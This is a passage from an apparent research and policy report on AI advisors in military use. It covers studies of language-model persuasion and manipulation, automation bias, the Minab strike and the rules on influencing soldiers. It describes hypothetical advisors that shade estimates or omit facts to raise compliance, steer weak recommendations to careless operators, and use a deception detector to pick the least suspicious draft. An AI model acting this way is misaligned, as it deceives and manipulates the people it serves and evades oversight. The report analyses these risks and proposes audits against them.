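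Modeling the listener may still help in conversation, even though tailoring had only a small effect. The models without background information could still read everything the participant wrote, so the comparison measures only what the background added. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. That advantage may have come partly from answering the objections people raised and partly from having more room for facts, but the study can't separate the two.

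Smaller studies have found mixed results from tailoring messages to the reader. *Sensed but Not Told*, a study of persuasion that adapts to physiological signals, cites some in which messages matched to a reader's personality beat generic ones and others in which tailoring added little. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two experiments. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, while appeals tailored to the wrong reader consistently did worse than generic ones. A machine with a mistaken model of someone may therefore be less persuasive than one with no model.

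### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read cards that favored one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. In half of those conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive.

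In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8 percent when not. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version did better on one belief measure in finance and one in health. Overall, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success.

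None of the eight tactics counted in the study requires an estimate of what a particular person believes. A model can appeal to fear without any information about the person it is addressing, so manipulation doesn't require accurate modeling. The study doesn't show how well the tactics would work if the model chose them to suit each person.

Testing a model in one setting also reveals little about how it will behave in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, including negotiations and tasks that the models carried out as agents. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each environment, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings of only six models are imprecise, but the result is a reason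 not to approve an advisor for a command post just because it behaved honestly in Minecraft.

### A machine that has known the person for months

None of these experiments lasted as long as a soldier might serve with a machine teammate. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, comes closest. In it, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships every day for five days. One version of the model had summaries of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on personalization, though personalization did affect how they shared information and sought advice. The researchers weren't trying to manipulate anyone, but if familiarity makes people easier to influence,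 a machine teammate could gain that advantage without modeling them.

Months of contact would also supply the information that the language models in these experiments were bad at obtaining. o3 rarely asked what its human targets thought, and Gemini 3 Pro identified what the attacker knew less than half the time, but both did very well in the games once the researchers gave them that information. A machine teammate with logs like those the ASIST programs received might not need to ask people for it.

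*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies tailor messages to people's opinions or demographic details. A machine teammate that models a person tracks a different kind of information, such as whether a medic has seen a marker on the map, which can't be inferred from her age or political party.

Military work resembles the structured games more than the political conversations in two ways. A medic who has just walked down a corridor will notice a false report that it is blocked, so a manipulative advisor would need to know where she has been. A busy medic may also read only one line, like those the ASIST advisors sent, so the machine can't make 22 claims and more depends on choosing the right sentence. This fits the bomb-disposal study by Li, Fan and colleagues, in which advice had more effect on later choices when it was based on a model of the player.

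The machine could also become less effective at manipulation over time. A soldier who catches one false report may doubt every later one, and errors in the machine's model of the soldier could make its messages less convincing. A machine that only chooses among true statements, like the persuaders in MindGames, avoids the risk of being caught in a false report.

The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about a teammate that steers particular decisions than about one that gradually changes a soldier's political views. Access to logs may matter more for steering decisions than skill at getting people to talk about themselves. Limiting what an advisor can store about each person would probably reduce the risk but would also make the advisor less helpful, because it needs the same logs to tell the medic what she has missed.

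### Modeling the deceiver

A program can also expose a deception by modeling what someone wants others to believe. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Avalon, a game with three loyal players and two secret saboteurs. In each round, a few players go on a quest, and any saboteur among them can anonymously make it fail. The players then argue about who was responsible.

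The detector plays as a loyal player. For each other player, it writes two explanations of their behavior, one assuming they are loyal and one assuming they are not, then rates how suspicious they are and estimates what they believe. For players it rates as highly suspicious, it also estimates what they want it to believe.

The training material covers 250 games and 37 tactics, from outright lies to misleading uses of the truth. Language models wrote nearly all of it. The example reasoning had identified both saboteurs by the end of 93.2 percent of the games, while a random guess would be right one time in six. On 25 games held back for testing, the best detector, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between people, every trained version did better than the same model without this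 training.

The smaller model beat the larger ones on generated games, whose dialogue used the same list of tactics as the training data. Deception is also easier to detect in Avalon than in a military unit, because a failed quest proves that someone on it was a saboteur. A soldier who gets a misleading message may never get such a clear sign.

Deceivers are also unusually common in Avalon, where they make up two players in five. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of deceivers and 10 percent of honest people. In Avalon, 86 percent of the people it flags would be deceivers. If only one person in a hundred were a deceiver, that share would fall to about 8 percent, and most of the detector's warnings would damage trust in honest teammates.

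To catch a machine advisor that misleads by omission, a detector would also need information about what the advisor left out and what the soldier already knew. Two machines would then be keeping track of what is in the soldier's mind. Another problem is that a deceiver could use a detector, such as the one Saad and colleagues have published, to test several draft messages and send whichever one it rates least suspicious.

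*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists cross-examining the system over several turns as a simpler method of detection. Xiao and colleagues tried this with an attacker that repeated its questions from different angles. Cross-examination cut the success rate of their best-trained defender from 42 to 31 percent but made almost no difference against Gemini 3 Pro, which fooled the ordinary attacker 34 percent of the time and the cross-examiner 35 percent.

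## Trust in AI advisors already in military service

American forces already act on recommendations from AI systems. Press accounts of the 2026 war on Iran describe officials relying too much on one such system. There is no public evidence that any fielded system tracks this reliance or exploits it.

### Getting airmen comfortable with AI

In 2026, the US Air Force began preparing its people to work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them. *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (Aviation A2Z, 2026) reports that the service launched the training in May, after adopting a strategy that calls for AI in operations, logistics, intelligence and command. The service is also testing whether AI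 can prepare the paperwork for promotions and awards, though people will still choose who gets them. This lets airmen learn about AI with little risk, but how well a program assembles award packages is little evidence of how it would perform in combat.

Advice from outside the service has been similar. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that the research organization RAND recommends certificates that airmen can combine over time. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises the key to boosting operators' trust in the uncrewed aircraft they will work with, Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, argued that trust is crucial when operators have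 only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants humans to begin "in the loop" and eventually move outside it, Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'*.

Most of these statements are about raising trust. That is reasonable if airmen trust AI less than it deserves, but it won't necessarily produce calibrated trust. Pilots can learn when to doubt a simulated wingman if it fails in the same conditions as the real one, but if it always works, they learn only to trust it more. If the aim were calibration, it would be a success when airmen stopped relying on an agent whose performance had worsened.

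Some of the Air Force's guidance is more cautious. According to the U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, its Doctrine Note 25-1 covers both the promise and the risks of AI. Stassis (2026), in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, reports that Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force cadets in May not to "submit" to AI. An article in War on the Rocks comes closest to asking for calibrated trust. It proposes a manual to help operators decide how much autonomy to allow on a given mission, based partly on how much attention they can spare. According to the article, operators have no reason to trust the machines without such guidance.

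### Whether knowing more about AI helps

Training could teach people when to doubt AI, or just make them more willing to use it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it too little.

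Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied whether they described the algorithm or analyst as extensively tested or still in testing.

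People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. This suggests that a short course could increase reliance on AI before people know enough to question it. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's backgrounds and did not assign anyone to training, so other differences could explain the pattern.

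The fall at the top is also less certain than it looks. In the fitted model, a background score *x* between 0 and 1 changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x²

The predicted switching rate peaks at a score of about 0.42 and falls back to about 20 percent at 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved. The 16 percent figure seems to belong to a perfect score, which nobody had. The predicted rate is therefore about the same for the most knowledgeable participants as for the least knowledgeable.

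Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which trains cadets to match their confidence in an AI system to its accuracy. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
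| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the source was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This is some evidence of better calibration, but the cadets were responding to a label, since the "tested" sources were no more accurate than the others.

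The difference between the groups is harder to attribute to the cadets' training. The civilians' practice scores were little better than chance, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they had surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and that training therefore seems to reduce overtrust but not undertrust. The published totals make this doubtful. The 45 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. If these were all rejections, participants rejected more than 80 percent of the correct advice. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already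 agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

Random advice also made the experiment unlike military service. Participants lost nothing on average by ignoring advice that was right half the time, but operators use a fielded system because they expect it to be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations has more reason to accept the next one without checking than a cadet who has seen five.

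### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main American example of such a system in use. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and generates plans for the attack. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This reduction also leaves far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

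On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the attacking forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that one strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 182.

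The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Investigators sent them to US Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Public explanations of the strike therefore rest largely on anonymous officials and on what journalists and other outsiders have pieced together.

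Many of the accounts cite **outdated intelligence**. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall had separated them since at least 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. Just Security describes reports that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information.

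Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials repeatedly ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts conflict on whether over-reliance on AI contributed to the deadly strike on an Iranian school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said the base had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. The sources thought AI might have caught the error by comparing satellite images. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in an unreleased review of the strike. They listed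 over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

These accounts may be less contradictory than they seem. If Maven drew on the old target list, it could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years earlier. An official who took the recommendation as independent confirmation would have counted the same outdated record twice. No published finding shows that this happened, but if it did, both the human record-keeping and the reliance on AI were part of the cause.

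David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, that person could have relied on Maven too much, because someone who approves a recommendation without checking it still makes the final decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

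Overtrust alone doesn't explain the ignored warnings. If CNN's sources are right, officials accepted the proposed targets but dismissed the alerts about them, apparently to save time. People who are short of time may rely on a machine they don't trust, so the accounts suggest too much reliance on the system but reveal little about how much anyone trusted it.

The pace left people less time to question the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and, according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would have checked targets one or two days before the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

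Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that no one will check the results afterwards. Those checks matter for trust as well as safety. Unlike the soldier in the scout-robot simulation, someone who approves a missile strike hundreds of miles away may never find out whether the advice was right, and without that information even a careful person can't adjust their trust to match the system's record.

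### Overtrust without a model of the user

No fielded military system is publicly known to model its users' beliefs or their trust in it. Public descriptions of Maven mention enemy positions, friendly units and munitions, but not users' state of mind. Unpublished features could do such modeling, but the evidence so far is that people can over-rely on a machine that does not model them.

Older accidents support this. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an organizational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the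 crew rejected the result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends better training, design and procedures, none of which requires the machine to model people.

Social modeling could help by identifying which operators have stopped checking. A high approval rate isn't enough to identify them, since most recommendations may be correct. Suppose instead that a targeting platform sometimes includes practice cases with a planted error, and that operators know this. A careful operator misses 20 percent of the planted errors and one who approves without looking misses 80 percent. (These numbers are invented.) If one operator in ten is the careless kind, the chance that someone who misses two planted errors in a row is careless is

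(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.064 / 0.100 = 0.64

There is still a 36 percent chance that this operator is careful and was unlucky, so a mild response makes sense. The platform could show the date of each satellite image more prominently or send the operator's next few approvals to a second reviewer.

A platform rewarded for the number of approved targets could use the same estimate to send its weakest recommendations to that operator. The operator would approve a faulty recommendation about 58 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2), compared with 20 percent for a careful operator. The platform could gain these approvals without sending any false messages, by choosing who sees each recommendation. Such a reward is plausible, since Feldstein says that militaries now use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

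A model of the operator would help less with warnings that people ignore on purpose. If officials at Minab dismissed the alerts to save time, a platform that also detected their haste would have added another alert that they could dismiss. To make a difference, it would have needed the ability to put the target on hold until someone checked the old intelligence, and commanders would have had to accept the delay.

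## Which rules cover a machine that influences its own side

Few rules would prevent a military system from using a model of its operators to win their approval. For example, an advisor might estimate that a road is 70 percent likely to be clear. Its model of one hesitant soldier predicts that she will take the road half the time if it gives her that figure, and 90 percent of the time if it writes "The road is clear". Its designers rewarded it when soldiers followed its advice, so it sends the second message. A subtler version gives her the correct figure but leaves out a report of fresh tire tracks, because she would probably stop if she knew.

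Both versions are manipulation because they exploit her judgment to get her moving. Whether any rule forbids them depends mostly on whether she is taking part in research or using equipment the army issued to her.

### Consent and deception in research

An experiment with this advisor would fall under the Common Rule, the policy that US agencies share for protecting people in research. The Defense Department's version, part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), covers systematic investigations meant to produce generalizable knowledge. It protects anyone from whom an investigator obtains information through an "intervention", which includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes. Sending the soldier a shaded message would therefore count as an intervention.

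An institutional review board normally has to approve such a study in advance. The board has at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution. But a study in a computer game may be exempt from most of the policy. The exemption is for "benign behavioral interventions", and playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. The intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting effect, and the participants must be adults who agree beforehand. A study that deceives people about "the nature or purposes of the research" loses the exemption unless they agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

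It is unclear whether this condition covers the shaded message. A false statement about a road in a game misleads the player about the game, but not necessarily about the research. If the experimenters introduced the advisor as a helper, though, the message would also mislead her about what they were testing. A cautious researcher would get the agreement in either case.

If the study isn't exempt, the board can still approve a consent form that doesn't mention the deception. It must find that:

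- the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or routine tests
- the research could not practicably be done otherwise
- any use of identifiable data is necessary
- the change will not harm participants' rights and welfare
- participants will get additional pertinent information afterwards, "whenever appropriate"

The last condition is the basis for debriefing, and its wording leaves the board some discretion. The board has no discretion over the requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Many people would want to know that the advisor might lie to them. A form could warn that some information may be inaccurate, but participants might then trust the advisor less than soldiers in the field would.

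Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, reprinted with Air Force additions in the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), adds protections for research that the Defense Department conducts or supports. Under a federal statute, section 980 of title 10, defense money can't pay for an experiment on how people respond to an intervention unless they consent in advance. The department can waive this only for research on medical products. Exempt studies fall outside the statute, but the exemption for benign interventions also requires participants to agree beforehand. Either way, researchers could not try the advisor on soldiers who didn't know they were in a study.

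Officers may not influence their subordinates to take part in research, and they must stay away from recruitment and consent sessions. When researchers recruit in a group setting for a study with more than minimal risk, an ombudsperson with no stake in the research must attend. These rules exist because soldiers find it hard to refuse a superior. A fielded machine advisor may carry some of the same authority, because a commander has told the unit to use it.

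The Air Force also requires researchers who use AI tools to describe how their study meets each of the department's ethical principles for AI, even if the study is exempt. The underlying instruction was still in force in 2026. MSU HRPP's *U.S. Department of Defense*, a page of Michigan State University's research manual, lists a second set of changes to the instruction that took effect in July 2025. Duke University Health System IRB's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) told researchers in June 2026 to comply with the instruction.

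### Where the review board's authority ends

None of these protections applies once the advisor is in service. The Common Rule does not count "authorized operational activities" in support of defense missions as research, and each agency decides which activities qualify. The instruction also excludes operational testing, as well as surveys and evaluations done only to assess a program for the officials who run or oversee it.

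Suppose the Air Force issues the advisor to 400 airmen. The office that manages it sends half of them the honest figure and half the shaded message, finds that shading raises compliance from 50 to 90 percent, and adopts it for everyone. If a laboratory ran the same trial to publish the result, a review board would have to consider it first. The program office could classify the trial as program evaluation and skip the board. The rule depends on the purpose of the trial, even though the airmen would get the same messages and run the same risks in both cases.

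The Air Force has narrowed this gap. It holds that a study designed to produce generalizable knowledge can't be purely operational, so a commander can't avoid review by labeling a scientific study operational. But this doesn't cover an office that only wants to tune its own advisor, because that office isn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

Researchers may also be able to study the advisor's logs without asking the airmen's permission. The Common Rule exempts research by or for a federal agency on information that the government collected for purposes other than research, if the agency follows certain privacy laws. An analyst could use the logs to find out which airmen respond best to shading. The rule also exempts research on identifiable information that is publicly available. The public ASIST archive could help answer the same question, although the people in it agreed to be in a study.

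### Rules for an advisor in use

In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None mentions honesty toward users. Traceability comes closest, because it calls for auditable methods and for the relevant personnel to understand how a system works. An inspector could cite it to demand the advisor's records. But an advisor that slants its messages would arguably satisfy the principle if it thoroughly documented the slanting.

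In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis with an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself. The strategy does not mention or repeal the 2020 principles, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach. It also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

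The strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and it makes objectivity a primary criterion for buying models. This may not help the soldier, because the shading in the test case isn't ideological and the advisor sends its messages without a prompt. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth defined responsible AI more broadly, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". Read literally, this definition would exclude an advisor that calls a doubtful road clear, but it might not exclude one that reports the right figure and leaves out the tire tracks.

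But another part of the strategy could lead the department to reward manipulation unintentionally. Hegseth directed officials to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Shading raises compliance, so an advisor that shades its messages will probably score higher on any measure of use. Mission results might reveal the harm, but they take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a single message.

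The strategy memo's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, evaluation and certification, the steps most likely to reveal that an advisor slants its messages. Defense One (2026) also counts "responsible AI" among the blockers, but the memo treats it under a separate heading. The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive them. The Common Rule is a regulation with its own waiver procedure, which normally requires public notice and alternative protections consistent with established research ethics, so it is doubtful that the board could bypass it.

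Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover an advisor that only sends text about roads. As revised in 2023, it requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It could become relevant if the advisor were part of a weapon system and recommended targets. Even then, it has no rule against misleading the person exercising that judgment. A human could make the final decision while relying on bad advice, as with the strike on Minab.

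A law on propaganda seems more relevant. *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, section 2241a of title 10 of the U.S. Code, forbids the Defense Department to spend money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" without specific legal authority. It was still in the code in July 2026. According to the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026), the 2026 appropriations law contains a second limit that covers the whole government and its private contractors.

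These limits probably don't apply to the test case. GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, once found that a State Department office had violated a similar restriction by preparing and spreading certain information to sway public debate on Latin America. The advisor, by contrast, sends an operational message to one soldier, who knows it comes from the army's software. If she is deployed abroad, the message isn't "within the United States" either. The law would come closer to applying if the advisor used its model of soldiers at American bases to build support for a weapons program.

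The European Union has a ban that fits the test case much better, but it exempts armed forces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An advisor that told an ambulance driver a flooded road was clear, in order to get her moving, could meet all of these conditions. The harm requirement makes the ban narrower than this report's definition of manipulation, which would also cover a shaded message that turned out to be harmless.

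Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act would therefore protect the ambulance driver from the software but not a soldier on the same road, even if the same company supplied both. The Act would not require the company to remove the shading from the military version, though the company might do so to avoid maintaining two products.

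### What suppliers can forbid

Companies that make general-purpose AI models could set their own limits, but their safety frameworks differ on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, focusing on models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale. An advisor that misleads one soldier about one road would be far below that threshold, though the same advisor issued to every unit in an army might not be.

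A supplier can also restrict use by contract. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested how far such restrictions bind a military customer. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for defense users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court mentions no limit on misleading American soldiers, so the policy may have allowed the test case even before the dispute.

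Anthropic would also have had trouble noticing it. The court found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the department used the model. One safeguard in the government version scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

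The government argues that decisions about lawful military force belong to officials who answer to voters and courts, and that a supplier should not be able to veto them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. If a commander has planned an operation around a model, a license dispute halfway through could disrupt it. The government also told the California court that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, which officials can't fully inspect.

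Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the limits reflected the company's understanding of how its models fail, not doubt about the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also considered existing law poorly suited to AI surveillance, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the department could decline to buy the model instead of damaging the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

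Two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that the government had backed away from claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude's continued use posed a national-security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered weighing the risks of new technology part of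 the Secretary's job.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November.

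Neither outcome would give suppliers much power over the test case. Even the court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. Hegseth's strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in every new AI contract from about July 2026. If a supplier's terms barred the department from using its model to mislead the soldiers who rely on it, the department could reject them unless the law already forbade the practice. The law mostly doesn't forbid it for an advisor in service. The government's argument about who should decide is persuasive, but it relies on the law to protect people from bad decisions, and the law gives these soldiers very little protection.

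A supplier could instead train a model to be honest with its users, and that training would shape its behavior whatever the contract allowed. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Honesty training would fit Hegseth's demand for truthful models. But the supplier would also be building in a restraint that officials could not easily inspect, which is close to what the government objected to in the Anthropic case. The training also would not help if the language model wrote honest sentences and separate software selected which of them to send.

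### Ways to check an advisor, and the objections to them

Since outside rules mostly don't apply to a fielded advisor, the department would have to check it directly. The simplest way is to log what the advisor estimated about the soldier and about the facts each time it sent a message. The ASIST advisors recorded the mental states behind their interventions so that researchers could examine them later. The proposal to do the same in fielded systems is an inference from those studies.

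The strongest objection is that the log would be dangerous. It would record which soldiers hesitate, obey or doubt the machine, so an enemy who stole it would learn more about the unit's weak points than the ASIST profiles revealed. Commanders could also use it to judge soldiers who never agreed to be assessed. The department has dealt with a similar problem in genetic research. Instruction 3216.02 requires a security review of studies that collect large amounts of genetic data on its personnel, and the Department of the Air Force treats more than 500 subjects, recruitment of entire units and the involvement of special operations forces as signs of high risk. A similar review could cover logs of soldiers' mental states, though this too is an inference and not an existing plan.

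Auditors could also examine what the advisor is rewarded for. Reading the reward would not be enough, because the scout robot's reward covered only injuries and time and still led to false advice. Auditors would also have to run the advisor with simulated soldiers who trust it, ignore it or defy it, and look for false or selective messages. Guo and colleagues proposed a reward for trust, which is a partial remedy. An audit by people outside the design team would go further, but that proposal is an inference from their results.

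Such audits would be expensive. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and a new model may respond differently to the same reward, so auditors would have to repeat the tests each time. An advisor could also pass with simulated soldiers and fail with real ones, since nobody knows how many soldiers defy a machine's advice. Auditors could save money by running a full audit when the reward changes and a shorter one for minor updates, but they would miss problems that come from the model itself.

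A more direct test compares the advice with the advisor's own best estimate. In the test case, the estimate was 70 percent but the message implied certainty. A single gap like this could be harmless simplification, because a soldier under fire may need a short answer more than a percentage. To check, auditors could take 100 logged situations in which the estimate was about 70 percent and run each one twice, changing only how compliant the advisor believes the soldier to be. If the advisor wrote "clear" 10 times for compliant soldiers and 60 times for hesitant ones, the difference would have to come from the estimate of compliance, because simplifying for speed would affect both groups equally. The same comparison would show whether the advisor leaves out the tire tracks more often for hesitant soldiers. This test is an inference from the scout simulation and from the experiment in which Vodrahalli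 and colleagues exaggerated an AI's confidence.

The main objection is that it could penalize useful adaptation. A good advisor should speak differently to a nervous recruit than to a veteran, and the recruit may be both less compliant and less informed. Auditors would therefore have to change the estimate of compliance without changing the estimate of knowledge. They could do this in a POMDP that stores the two as separate numbers. A language model may not separate them, and may have no stable best estimate to compare with its advice. In that case, auditors could only change the facts it receives about the soldier, such as how often she has rejected advice, and see whether its description of the road changes.

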